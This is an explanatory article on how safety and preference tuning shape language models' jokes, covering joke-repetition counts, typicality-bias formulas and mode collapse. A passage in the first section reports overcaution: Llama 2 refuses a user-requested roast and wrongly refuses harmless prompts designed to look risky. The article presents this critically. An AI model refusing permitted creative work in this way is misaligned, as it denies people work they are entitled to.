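# How safety and preference tuning affect humour and comedic writing in language models

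## How chat models are trained, and why training could affect jokes

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Their comic writing has a poor reputation. An early version of ChatGPT drew most of its jokes from a set of 25, assistants refuse to write some dark or insulting material, and comedians who write with them complain that the results are bland.

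The further training that developers call post-training is a plausible cause of chat models' problems with humour, and people often blame it. However, it includes several procedures with different aims, and repeating the same good joke every day is a different problem from telling bad jokes or refusing to tell any. This section follows one prompt, "Tell me a joke", through the whole training process.

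### One prompt, stage by stage

Developers start with a base model, which they train only to predict text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using about six trillion tokens for this stage in a model family whose data and intermediate versions are public. Given "Tell me a joke", a base model continues the text as it would any document, rather than treating it as a request. The continuation may be a joke, a short story in which a boy replies that he doesn't know any, or a list of other things to say to a chatbot. Software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so a second run produces a different continuation. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. Base models can therefore produce a wide range of comedy, but they don't reliably produce a joke when asked. In Conjecture's *Mysteries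 of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher Janus compared the prompt to a window onto many possible worlds, with each new sample following a different one.

The word "base" has since come to be used a little more loosely. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into a late phase of base training to prepare the model for the training that follows. A before-and-after comparison that starts from a recent base model may therefore understate the effect of assistant-style text.

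Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model trains on prompts paired with answers and learns to imitate the answers. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report collecting 27,540 such examples from annotators. Llama 2 is an older Meta model with an unusually full public account of its training. After SFT, a model responds to "Tell me a joke" with a joke, in the voice of a helpful reply. It also picks up the taste of whoever wrote the examples, and the writer is often another model. Each of Olmo 3's SFT sets has more than two million examples, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources for the chat version. If those models tended to repeat certain jokes, Olmo could have picked them up by imitation.

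Preference tuning works from comparisons. Llama 2's annotators wrote a prompt, looked at two responses and chose one. A second network, the reward model, then learned to predict the choices. For a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y_c* and a rejected answer *y_r*, its training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

where *r* is the score and σ squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust the chat model to earn higher scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the probabilities it started with. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs.

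The score depends on one prompt and one answer, so a joke the model has told a thousand times scores the same as it did the first time. Only the drift penalty preserves variety in the answers. If raters also tend to prefer familiar text (the typicality bias), the familiar joke has a further advantage.

Preference data can be made without human judgments. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a large Qwen model's answers as the chosen ones and a very small Qwen model's answers as the rejected ones, without having a person compare them. Anything this training teaches about jokes comes from how the two models' jokes differ.

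Safety tuning is part of both stages. Touvron and colleagues had annotators write prompts likely to draw out bad behaviour, then write safe replies to them. In one example, a user asks for a brutal roast with swearing. The annotator declines, says that hurting someone's feelings on purpose is never acceptable, and offers constructive feedback. During RLHF, the team used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They used only the safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially risky or the answer's safety score fell below 0.15. An edgy joke that met either condition therefore earned nothing for being funny. In the Olmo 3 reasoning model, safety prompts make up about 4% of the SFT examples and 6% of the DPO prompts.

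More safety data also made Llama 2 refuse more harmless requests. It wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that the team had designed to look dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". Many requests for comedy probably resemble those 210 prompts more than ordinary ones.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Ettinger and colleagues compare a maths answer with the known solution, run code against tests, and use a program to check whether a reply followed formatting instructions. No comparable test exists for jokes, so they can enter this stage only through the general-chat prompts, which make up about a fifth of the total for the reasoning model. Another language model scores replies to these prompts between 0 and 1. The team also dropped the drift penalty at this stage to allow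 freer updates.

A training stage can change more than it is meant to. When the Olmo team ran this last stage about three times as long on their larger model, maths and instruction-following improved, as intended. But the score on a test of chat quality fell by five points, and the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although the training set has no safety category.

The popular idea that RLHF makes language models repetitive had weak support from the beginning. Janus's post borrowed the term "mode collapse" from generative adversarial networks, earlier generators that often produced the same few outputs, and applied it to text-davinci-002, a tuned OpenAI model. When Janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while the tuned model strongly favoured 97. Janus blamed RLHF, then learned that OpenAI hadn't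 used RLHF on that model. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explained that OpenAI had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. The reply reported more collapse in that model than in RLHF models, some of which gave more varied output than base models. Touvron and colleagues found that RLHF narrowed Llama 2's answers to factual questions, but its responses to prompts like "Write a poem" stayed roughly as varied as they were after SFT.

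### Refusals inside and outside the model

A trained refusal is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone who downloads the weights also gets the refusal. A product filter is a separate program that screens the user's message or the model's reply and blocks what it flags. Touvron and colleagues published sample code that developers can use to screen both. A company can also place standing instructions before every conversation, which changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

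A joke stopped by a safety filter and one stopped by the model's training can look the same to a user. Running the weights alone would show whether the joke appears without the filter, but outsiders can't do that with a closed product. The twenty comedians interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) objected to both safety filtering and instruction-tuned models, mostly without separating the two, and complaints of that kind don't show which one stopped the joke.

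### What makes a joke vulnerable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* examines three traditional theories of laughter: superiority, relief and incongruity. Incongruity is the leading theory according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humor* (2006), which lists ambiguity, logical impossibility, irrelevance and inappropriateness as forms of it. In a joke, the setup builds an expectation and the punchline breaks it. For example, in "My dentist says I need a crown. Finally, somebody noticed," the first sentence seems to refer to a dental crown, but the second makes sense only if the crown is the kind a monarch wears.

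If a punchline has to be unexpected, training that shifts probability towards the likeliest text should make jokes worse. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) argues that the problem starts earlier, with next-token prediction itself, which conflicts with surprise. That would make base models unfunny too, but the argument seems too quick. A base model learns to match its training text, including surprising punchlines. When the context is clearly a page of jokes, a well-known punchline can be highly probable for the model and still surprise a listener. Favouring likely text is a greater risk to new jokes, and to old jokes the listener has already heard.

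A joke can still be funny the second time. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* (2022) points out that people enjoy re-watching sitcoms when they know what is coming, and objects that "incongruity" can be stretched after the fact to cover anything funny. Incongruity theory therefore gives a reason to worry that training could make jokes less funny, but not much more.

In *Benign Violations* (2010), McGraw and Warren proposed that people laugh when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time. They tested three things that can make a violation seem harmless: another norm that permits it, a weak attachment to the norm it breaks, and psychological distance. McGraw's website illustrates weak attachment with a church that gives away a Hummer, which people who aren't religious find funny.

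Training a model to avoid harm could suppress the violations that jokes need under the benign violation theory, but a violation needn't offend anyone. In Medical Xpress' *People think immoral behavior is funny* (2010), McGraw extends the theory to puns, which break one rule of language while obeying another. The theory therefore predicts that safety tuning will reduce insults, jokes about taboo subjects and some satire, while wordplay such as the dentist's crown pun will survive best.

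It also shows what went wrong with the Llama 2 roast. The user had asked for the insult, and that request supplied a norm under which the insult was acceptable. The annotator who refused responded to the violation but ignored the request that made it benign.

### Funniness, range and refusal

Three outcomes need separate measurements. Funniness is how highly people, or a model used in their place, rate the humour of a single piece. Range is how many different jokes, topics and comic forms a model produces over repeated requests. Refusal means declining all or part of a request.

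Post-training can make a model's jokes funnier while reducing their variety and increasing refusals, as an invented example shows. A developer sends a model 100 requests for a joke about dentists, ten of which ask for something cruel. Before post-training, the model produces 70 different jokes, which raters score at an average of 2.1 out of 5, and it declines no requests. Afterwards, it produces six different jokes with an average score of 3.4, and it declines eight of the ten cruel requests. This helps someone who wants one joke, but someone writing ten minutes of material about dentists has only six jokes to use, most of them mild.

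The measurements can also affect each other. If researchers leave refusals out of the ratings, the average may rise only because the riskiest requests are no longer counted. Raters who see jokes one at a time can't notice when a model keeps repeating the same one.

### Suppressed, lost or never learned

When a tuned model does poorly at humour, the ability may be suppressed, meaning the model still has it but doesn't show it by default. It may be lost, meaning post-training removed it. Or the model may never have learned it, in which case the base model lacks it too.

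Finding out whether an ability was never there, was suppressed or was lost requires testing both the base model and the tuned one. If the base model fails even with a fair chance, such as a page of good jokes to continue and plenty of samples, the ability was probably never there. If the base model succeeds, the next step is to change the tuned model's prompt or sampling while leaving its weights alone. If the ability returns, and the prompt didn't already contain the jokes, training had suppressed it. If it returns only with more training, "lost" is the better word. Loss is harder to establish than suppression, because a single success proves suppression, while a better prompt might still succeed where all the earlier ones failed.

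The Conjecture post shows that this distinction can be hard to draw in practice. Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed text-davinci-002's stock answer, and at 1.9 the output became incoherent. Yet most of the model's top-ranked tokens were still sensible, with probabilities reduced to almost zero. That looks like suppression, but of a kind that no single setting undoes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue for the suppression explanation more generally, because asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities restores variety that asking for one joke does not.

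Llama 2 is closer to a case of lost ability. Its third RLHF version got worse at rhyming, and Touvron and colleagues fixed this by training later versions on the best samples from all the earlier ones. Some prompt might also have restored the rhyming, so the ability may not have been lost.

The answer may also differ for each of the three outcomes. Training could suppress a model's range even if the model was never really funny. And a model that refuses to write the cruel dentist joke, but writes it when the user asks for a line for a villain in a play, still has the ability to write it.

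## Counting how often chat models repeat the same jokes

The usual evidence that chat models repeat their jokes comes from January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, and 25 jokes made up about 90% of the answers. That version of ChatGPT is outdated, but the experiment still matters because it gives exact counts, which most later complaints about repetition lack.

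### A thousand requests

While trying out ChatGPT, the two researchers had noticed that it often repeated jokes word for word, and that the jokes were surprisingly polished. They suspected that it was reproducing jokes from its training text, or even reading them from a list built into the product. They couldn't inspect the model, so they tested this by repeatedly asking it for jokes.

They wrote ten requests, including "Can you tell me a joke, please?" and "I would love to hear a joke," and sent them through the public website between 22 and 31 January, at no more than 74 an hour. Each request started a new conversation, so earlier jokes couldn't influence later ones. One wording, "Do you know any good jokes?", produced several jokes at once, which brought the total to 1,008. Otherwise the wording apparently made no noticeable difference, though the paper's sentence reporting this seems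 to be missing a "not".

Jentzsch and Kersting next had to decide which answers were the same joke. Removing exact duplicates left 348 texts. Many of those differed only in line breaks or in an opening such as "How about this one", and stripping these out left 128. They then merged different wordings of the same pun. A bicycle that falls over and a bicycle that can't stand up by itself are both "two-tired", so they count as one joke. This left the 25 frequent jokes and some rarer answers.

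The paper gives two totals for how many of the 1,008 answers were one of the 25 jokes, 917 in one passage and 909 in another. The individual counts in the appendix add up to 920. All three figures come to 90% or 91%, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the result.

The five commonest jokes made up well over half of the answers:

| Joke | Times told | Share of 1,008 | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
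| The scarecrow wins an award for being outstanding in his field | 140 | 13.9% | 1.93% |
| The tomato turns red because it saw the salad dressing | 122 | 12.1% | 1.46% |
| The maths book is sad because it has too many problems | 121 | 12.0% | 1.44% |
| Scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything | 119 | 11.8% | 1.39% |
| The cookie goes to the doctor because it feels crumbly | 79 | 7.8% | 0.61% |

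The jokes were also alike in form. All but one of the 1,008 consisted of a question and an answer, and the researchers found that almost all relied on a pun. Of the 25 on the list, 24 begin with "Why". Four are about a trip to the doctor, two by a computer, one by a cookie and one by a banana. The list has no knock-knock jokes, light-bulb jokes or stories about three men in a bar, though these would also be sensible responses to a request for a joke.

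### The effective number of jokes

"Twenty-five jokes" makes ChatGPT's range sound wider than it was, because the scarecrow joke came up 140 times and the joke in 25th place only five times. A better measure starts from the chance that two separate requests return the same joke. If joke *i* makes up a share *p_i* of the answers, the chance that both requests return that joke is *p_i* × *p_i*. Adding this up over all the jokes gives

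P(same joke) = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The first five terms, shown in the last column of the table, sum to about 6.8%. The other twenty jokes add less than one percentage point, for a total of 7.7%. The rare answers outside the list hardly change the total.

The inverse of this probability is the effective number of jokes, meaning the number of equally common jokes that would produce the same chance of a match. Ecologists use the same calculation to measure species diversity. The top five jokes alone put the effective number below 15 (1 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 14.6), and the full list brings it down to 13. ChatGPT therefore repeated itself as often as a program that picks at random from 13 jokes. If ten people each asked for one joke, an average of three or four of the 45 possible pairs would get the same one.

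A program that drew evenly from a built-in list of 25 jokes would tell each one about 40 times in 1,008 answers. Jentzsch and Kersting found uneven counts, which they took as evidence against a built-in list.

Some of the unevenness may come from the website's settings rather than the model. A temperature of *T* changes each token's probability *p* to something proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), so a temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single token decided between the scarecrow and the cookie, whose counts of 140 and 79 give odds of about 1.8 to 1. If the website was running at a temperature of 0.5, the same model at a temperature of 1 would have odds of only 1.3 to 1. The researchers couldn't find out the temperature, or whether OpenAI had placed standing instructions before each conversation. The temperature can't have been zero,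 since ten fixed requests would then have produced roughly ten fixed answers, not 348 different texts.

Starting each request in an empty conversation also affects how often jokes repeat. A person who was asked for a joke a thousand times, and forgot each occasion before the next, would probably tell a few favourites repeatedly. Jentzsch and Kersting point out that people mostly retell jokes they have heard. The effective number of 13 describes the first joke in a conversation. It's a fair measure of what thousands of separate users receive, but ChatGPT could produce many more jokes if someone kept asking or named a subject.

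### Recalled jokes and altered ones

Jentzsch and Kersting found all 25 jokes already on the web, word for word, using an ordinary search. They concluded that ChatGPT hadn't composed them.

The rarer answers are more informative about how the model produced jokes. About half of the 99 answers outside the list were altered versions of jokes on it. Some alterations were harmless. A chicken crossed the playground to get to the other slide in 33 answers, while the traditional version with the road appeared only seven times, and once the chicken became a duck. The sad maths book became a physics book, which weakens the joke, but the pun still works because physics books also contain problems.

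Other changes broke the joke. In three answers, a physics book was sad because it had so many formulas to memorise and so few friends to share them with, which contains no pun. In another, a cookie went to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized".

ChatGPT's most revealing error mixed up two jokes about a blender. In one joke on the list, a man puts his money in a blender to make liquid assets. In a rarer one, he puts his watch in a blender because he wants to make time fly. Twice, ChatGPT had him put his money in the blender to make time fly. A model that picks one token at a time could make this mistake, because both punchlines become likely once the blender appears and it sometimes picks the wrong one, but a program that reads complete jokes from a list would not. The broken jokes are therefore better evidence against a built-in list than the uneven counts, which a list that favoured some jokes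 would also produce.

ChatGPT invented more when the researchers named a subject, which they did in a few requests made by hand, separately from the thousand. Asked about machine learning, it offered a neural network that went to therapy because it was suffering from overfitting (fitting its training examples too closely to cope with new ones). A joke about cats, in which the cat put its paw in the air to catch a snowflake, had the right form but no comic idea. A joke about a physics student who broke up with a lab partner because there was no chemistry worked better, but it closely resembled an existing joke about two teachers. Jentzsch and Kersting had the impression that the jokes got worse as the subject moved away from familiar material. That's a reasonable guess, but they tried too few examples to confirm it.

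They also asked ChatGPT to explain the 25 jokes. It explained 23 of them correctly, including puns that depend on sound, such as a banana that isn't "peeling" well. It also confidently explained "a-cookie-dized" as a play on "categorized".

In a further test, the researchers rewrote the jokes and asked ChatGPT what kind of sentence each one was. It classified all the originals as jokes. It classified roughly half as jokes when they removed the pun but kept the question format and the silly subject, and a similar share when they kept the pun but turned the question into a plain statement. When they removed the pun along with either the format or the subject, it classified none as jokes. ChatGPT had evidently learned something about how puns work, but it relied about as much on the format and subject.

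These results are consistent with a model that recalls stock jokes by default and fills their templates with new material when something in the request prompts it to. They don't show that the model could only recall jokes. None of the ten wordings of the request asked for a new joke, and an old one is the easiest way to satisfy a request for any joke.

### Newer models

OpenAI has replaced that model many times, so the 2023 figures can't describe a current one, but people still use them that way. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, cite the 25 jokes as their evidence that models repeat themselves. Their system, which won the English and Chinese parts of a 2026 joke-writing contest, used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 to write 50 candidate jokes for each task, then kept only one from each group of near-duplicates. This filtering suggests that they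 expected recent models to repeat themselves, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

Most of the direct evidence from 2025 comes from spot checks. In the forum post *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, the writer asked OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a funny joke, and all three told the one about atoms. The writer then asked each model for five more jokes, and only the one about skeletons not having the guts to fight each other appeared in more than one set. Both jokes are on the 2023 ChatGPT list. The further jokes mostly differed between models, which is another reason not to treat a model's first joke as the limit of its range.

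When Midwest Frontier AI, a consultancy, asked GPT-5 for a joke about coffee, it replied with one in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. That joke ranked 14th on the 2023 list. Axios' *AI asks* (November 2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok for the funniest joke each knew, and reported that they copied each other. The article also mentions a finding by the news site 404 Media that Google's video generator Veo 3 repeatedly produced men telling the same joke when asked for stand-up clips.

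These checks show that models were still telling the old jokes in 2025, but one answer per model can't establish how often each joke comes up. A model that tells the atoms joke 12% of the time could have produced the same result as one that tells it 90% of the time.

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) looked at larger sets of jokes in *Persona Generators*, although repetition wasn't their main subject. They were developing software at Google DeepMind to write descriptions of a varied set of fictional people for simulations. In one test, Google's Gemma 3 27B model played the characters and told jokes. A second model turned each joke into a list of numbers, so that jokes with similar content had similar numbers, and the team plotted the results on a two-dimensional map.

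The team compared their best software with four simpler sources of characters. One source supplied people who matched the demographics of the United States, and another supplied only a name. With most of the simpler sources, the jokes gathered in a few clusters about skeletons, atoms, a snail that walks into a car dealership, and somebody called "Old man Hemlock". Of these, only skeletons and atoms are on ChatGPT's 2023 list. The jokes told by characters from the team's best software clustered less and included some dry and dark ones.

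This is stronger evidence than a single request would give, because the jokes bunched together even though the model was playing different people. But the map has no counts, so it can't be used to calculate an effective number to compare with ChatGPT's 13. Role-play also differs from a plain request for a joke, and Gemma 3 27B is a fairly small model from 2025.

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who now works independently, made the best-known recent statements on the subject. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that ChatGPT "only has like three jokes" (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). His broader point was that a model's outputs can each look fine while together covering only a tiny part of what is possible. He suspected that AI companies tolerate this because most of the tasks they care about don't require variety.

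Karpathy discussed jokes again in March 2026 on the podcast No Priors. This time the host, Sarah Guo, made the remark about three jokes. Karpathy said that current models can work on programming tasks for hours but still tell the atoms joke they told three or four years earlier. He attributed this to reinforcement learning, which improves whatever the companies can check and reward but leaves out jokes.

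"Three jokes" is an exaggeration, though perhaps not a wild one, since the top three jokes made up 38% of ChatGPT's answers in 2023. Karpathy is an informed observer, but he was speaking from experience and gave no counts. The neglect he describes could explain why a model's jokes haven't improved since 2023, but not why their range was already so narrow then, before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a standard stage of training. He also doesn't distinguish how funny the jokes are from how varied they are.

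*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) applies large-scale repeated sampling to poetry rather than jokes, examining about 1.1 million poems from 16 models in five families. The models relied heavily on a small set of stock words, opening phrases and rhyming pairs. But they all also produced a long tail of less common material, and each had a distinctive vocabulary that overall similarity scores can hide.

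If jokes follow the same pattern, a thousand requests are enough to identify the most common ones but far too few to catalogue the rare ones. A joke that appears once in 5,000 answers has about an 82% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,008.

### Training text or tuning

None of these counts shows that post-training caused the repetition. Jentzsch and Kersting had access only to the finished chat model, so they couldn't run the same test on its base model. The repetition may come from the training text instead, because a joke that is common on the web is likely to be common there too.

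The 2023 counts don't show whether post-training made the scarecrow joke more frequent. If it made up 5% of the jokes in a base model's training text, a model that matched that text perfectly would tell it 5% of the time when continuing a page of jokes, and post-training would be responsible for the rise to 14%. If the figure in the training text was already 14%, post-training only made ChatGPT tell the joke on request. Jentzsch and Kersting guessed that ChatGPT had memorised the jokes it repeated most during training, perhaps in the RLHF step, and said they would test this if they got access to the details. If post-training did favour these jokes, the example answers or the raters' typicality bias could be the reason.

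OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train on web text and tune their models to please people, so either practice could explain why their models tell the same joke about atoms. A third possibility is that newer models learned it from older ones. People have posted ChatGPT's jokes online since 2022, and a later model trained on those posts can learn to answer "Tell me a joke" with the one about atoms. For example, Jentzsch and Kersting's own paper opens with a picture of ChatGPT telling that joke and prints the other 24 in an appendix.

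Researchers with access to the training text can investigate this directly. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) does so for a story that language models keep writing about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. It describes itself as the first study, to its authors' knowledge, to trace a specific case of mode collapse back to training input. The same could be done for the scarecrow joke in a model family with public training data, such as Olmo 3. Searching the base model's training text would show how common the joke was before tuning, and searching the fine-tuning and preference data would show whether that data reinforced it.

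## Why preference training would favour familiar jokes

Zhang and colleagues argue that preference tuning makes a base model's common jokes even more common, because the people who compare answers tend to prefer familiar text, and training can turn a slight preference into a large difference in how often each answer appears. The argument applies even if every joke is harmless, so safety tuning may not be what makes chat models bland.

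### A reward that includes familiarity

Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure, judge easily read text to be truer and better, and scrutinise information less when it fits their expectations. Zhang and colleagues inferred that raters would favour conventional answers over equally good unusual ones, the tendency they call typicality bias. They built it into the reward. Leaving out the prompt to keep the notation short, the reward for an answer *y* is

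r(y) = t(y) + α log p(y)

where *t(y)* is the answer's true quality, *p(y)* is its probability under the base model, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. (The full version has a noise term, which is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels out.) The base model's probability is a reasonable measure of typicality because the model learned to match an enormous amount of writing. If α is zero, raters judge quality alone. If α is positive, an answer with twice the base probability of another earns about 0.69α extra for being familiar.

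If one answer's reward is higher by *d*, raters prefer it with probability σ(*d*), where σ is the same function used in training the reward model. A lead of 0.4, for example, means they prefer it about 60% of the time.

### How the bias becomes a power

RLHF looks for the tuned model, with probabilities *q(y)*, that maximises the average of

r(y) − β log( q(y) / p(y) )

over the answers it gives. The second term is the penalty for drifting from the base model. Its average is called the KL divergence, and β sets how strongly it counts.

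Suppose training has found the best possible *q*. Moving a little probability from one joke to another can't improve the average any further, so the expression above must have the same value for every joke. If it were higher for the atoms joke than for the scarecrow joke, telling the atoms joke slightly more often would help. Setting the expression equal to a constant and solving for *q(y)* gives

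q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

where ∝ means "proportional to". *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a formal proof. DPO fits a model of the same form, so the result covers both methods.

The last step is to substitute the biased reward. The familiarity part, exp(α log *p(y)* / β), is the same as *p(y)* raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the *p(y)* already there gives

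q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp( t(y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes the power γ greater than 1, which makes likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer.

The penalty for departing from the reference model helps explain why preference training would favour familiar jokes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) splits this penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that rewards text that is likely under the reference model. When answers are equally good and raters are unbiased, the two parts balance and the tuned model keeps the reference model's probabilities. Typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text, strengthens the reward for likely text but not the reward for variety.

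### Four coffee jokes

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four jokes about coffee. Suppose all four are equally good, the base model tells them with the invented probabilities below, and α is twice β, so the power is 3.

| Joke | Base probability | Cubed | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee files a police report because it got mugged | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
| Espresso may not solve every problem, but it's a good shot | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.27 |
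| Sad coffee is "depresso" | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| Cold brew is coffee that took a gap year | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The cubes add up to 0.1, so dividing each by 0.1 gives the last column. The mugging joke was four times as common as the cold brew joke and is now 64 times as common, although neither is funnier than before. The effective number of jokes falls from 3.3 to 2.0. If the power were 10 instead of 3, the mugging joke would make up about 95% of the answers.

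In a blog post about their paper, Zhang, Yu and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all answering a request for a coffee joke with the same pun about coffee getting mugged. This fits the formula, because if their base models shared a favourite joke, raising probabilities to a power would keep it ahead of other equally good jokes.

The formula doesn't fit every case of collapse, though. In Janus's random-number test, the formula would have made 42, the base model's slight favourite, dominant, but the tuned model favoured 97. The derivation doesn't strictly apply there, because OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on that model, but the example shows that tuning can also create a new favourite.

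### Evidence from human ratings

To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and estimated how well the difference within each pair predicted which answer was rated more helpful.

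The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. Both are far enough from zero that chance is a very unlikely explanation. The effect is moderate. The fitted model predicts that an answer wins about 59% of the time when it is more typical than the other by one standard deviation of the differences. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

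In four other preference datasets, five smaller base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability between 54% and 62% of the time. These comparisons are weaker because they don't hold correctness fixed, and in one dataset the judgments came from GPT-4 rather than people.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more probable than a muddled one, and the regression would count the raters' preference for clarity as typicality bias. Length may also distort the estimate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that human raters tend to prefer longer answers. Later tokens are often easier to predict because they have more context, so a long answer can have a higher average probability per token. The reported regressions don't adjust for length, so some of the measured α could be a preference for longer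 answers.

The estimate also can't go straight into the formula for γ, because HelpSteer's α applies to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 20-token joke, the whole-text figure is 20 times the average, so the equivalent weight is 0.57 ÷ 20, or about 0.03. With β at 0.1, the power is about 1.3, and the mugging joke rises from 40% to 44%. With β at 0.01, the power is about 3.9, and the joke reaches 71%. The data are evidence of a bias, but whether it's large enough to cause collapse depends on how weak the drift penalty is.

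### When jokes don't tie

The coffee calculation assumes that the jokes are equally good. Zhang and colleagues give joke writing as an example of a task where many answers tie, and they note that the ties need only be approximate. It seems plausible that competent puns on the same subject are about equally good, since few people could say whether "depresso" is a better joke than the espresso shot.

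Quality varies a great deal across comedy, and the formula is very sensitive to it. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.2, the power is again 3. If unbiased raters preferred the cold brew joke to the mugging joke about 60% of the time, its quality would offset its lower familiarity, and the tuned model would produce the two equally often. If they preferred it 70% of the time, the model would produce it about 75 times as often as the mugging joke. The output would still be repetitive, but the repeated joke would be the better one. The theory therefore predicts that stale jokes will dominate only where raters see little difference in quality.

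Familiarity may also work differently in comedy, because it makes an explanation easier to follow but takes the surprise out of a punchline. Raters who already know the scarecrow joke might mark it down, so α could be smaller for jokes than for other answers, or even negative. Raters who have never heard it would see only a polished pun. HelpSteer can't settle this, because correctness hardly applies to jokes. A direct test would need pairs of jokes that are equally funny on first hearing, and raters who differ in which ones they already know.

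The derivation also rests on the simplifying assumptions that training reaches the optimum, though developers may stop earlier, and that the penalty measures drift from the base model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the usual starting point as the model after SFT. If SFT has already narrowed the range of jokes, preference tuning starts from that narrower range.

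SFT doesn't have to make a model's jokes less varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured variety by the chance that two answers match, the same measure that gives the effective number of jokes. They fine-tuned four small models on human survey responses and on people's solutions to programming problems. With enough examples, each model's variety moved close to that of the human data, even though on the programming problems some models had started out too varied and others not varied enough. Repetitive examples would presumably have the opposite effect, so the training data remains a rival explanation for collapse.

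### Collapse without biased raters

Collapse can happen without typicality bias. Xiao and colleagues consider two answers, one preferred by 51% of raters and the other by 49%. A reward model that captures this split perfectly scores the first answer slightly higher. With no drift penalty, a language model maximises its reward by giving that answer every time.

A penalty softens this, by an amount that depends on β. Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often. The 51–49 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04, and the formula gives these results:

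| β | Share of answers going to the 51% favourite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 98% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% |

The gap in rewards is tiny, but the formula divides it by β and then takes the exponential, which can produce a large difference in probability. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that a model in this situation has learned exactly what its objective specifies. A better training algorithm would only bring it closer to the collapsed optimum.

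*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the same formula to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that every answer the starting model can give keeps a probability above zero. But at a β of 0.001, the 49% answer would appear less than once in a hundred million billion attempts.

If rewards are equal and raters are unbiased, the formula leaves the proportions between answers unchanged, so the four coffee jokes would stay at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a problem too, since a good answer that starts out rare stays rare however weak the penalty is. Typicality bias can narrow a set of jokes that would otherwise earn equal rewards, while a weak penalty narrows the set only if rewards differ at least slightly.

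In practice, training can collapse variety even when answers earn equal rewards, if the model can't represent the ideal mixture of answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with very simple models that choose each token based only on the one before. The reward depended only on whether an output was valid, not on human ratings. Training eight random base models with a β of 0.02 raised the average share of valid outputs to 99.6%, but variety fell close to its minimum. Another model of the same type stayed much closer to the target mixture, but only 43% of its outputs were valid. Large language models are far more flexible, so the experiment shows that this kind of collapse is possible, but not how much of it happens in chat models.

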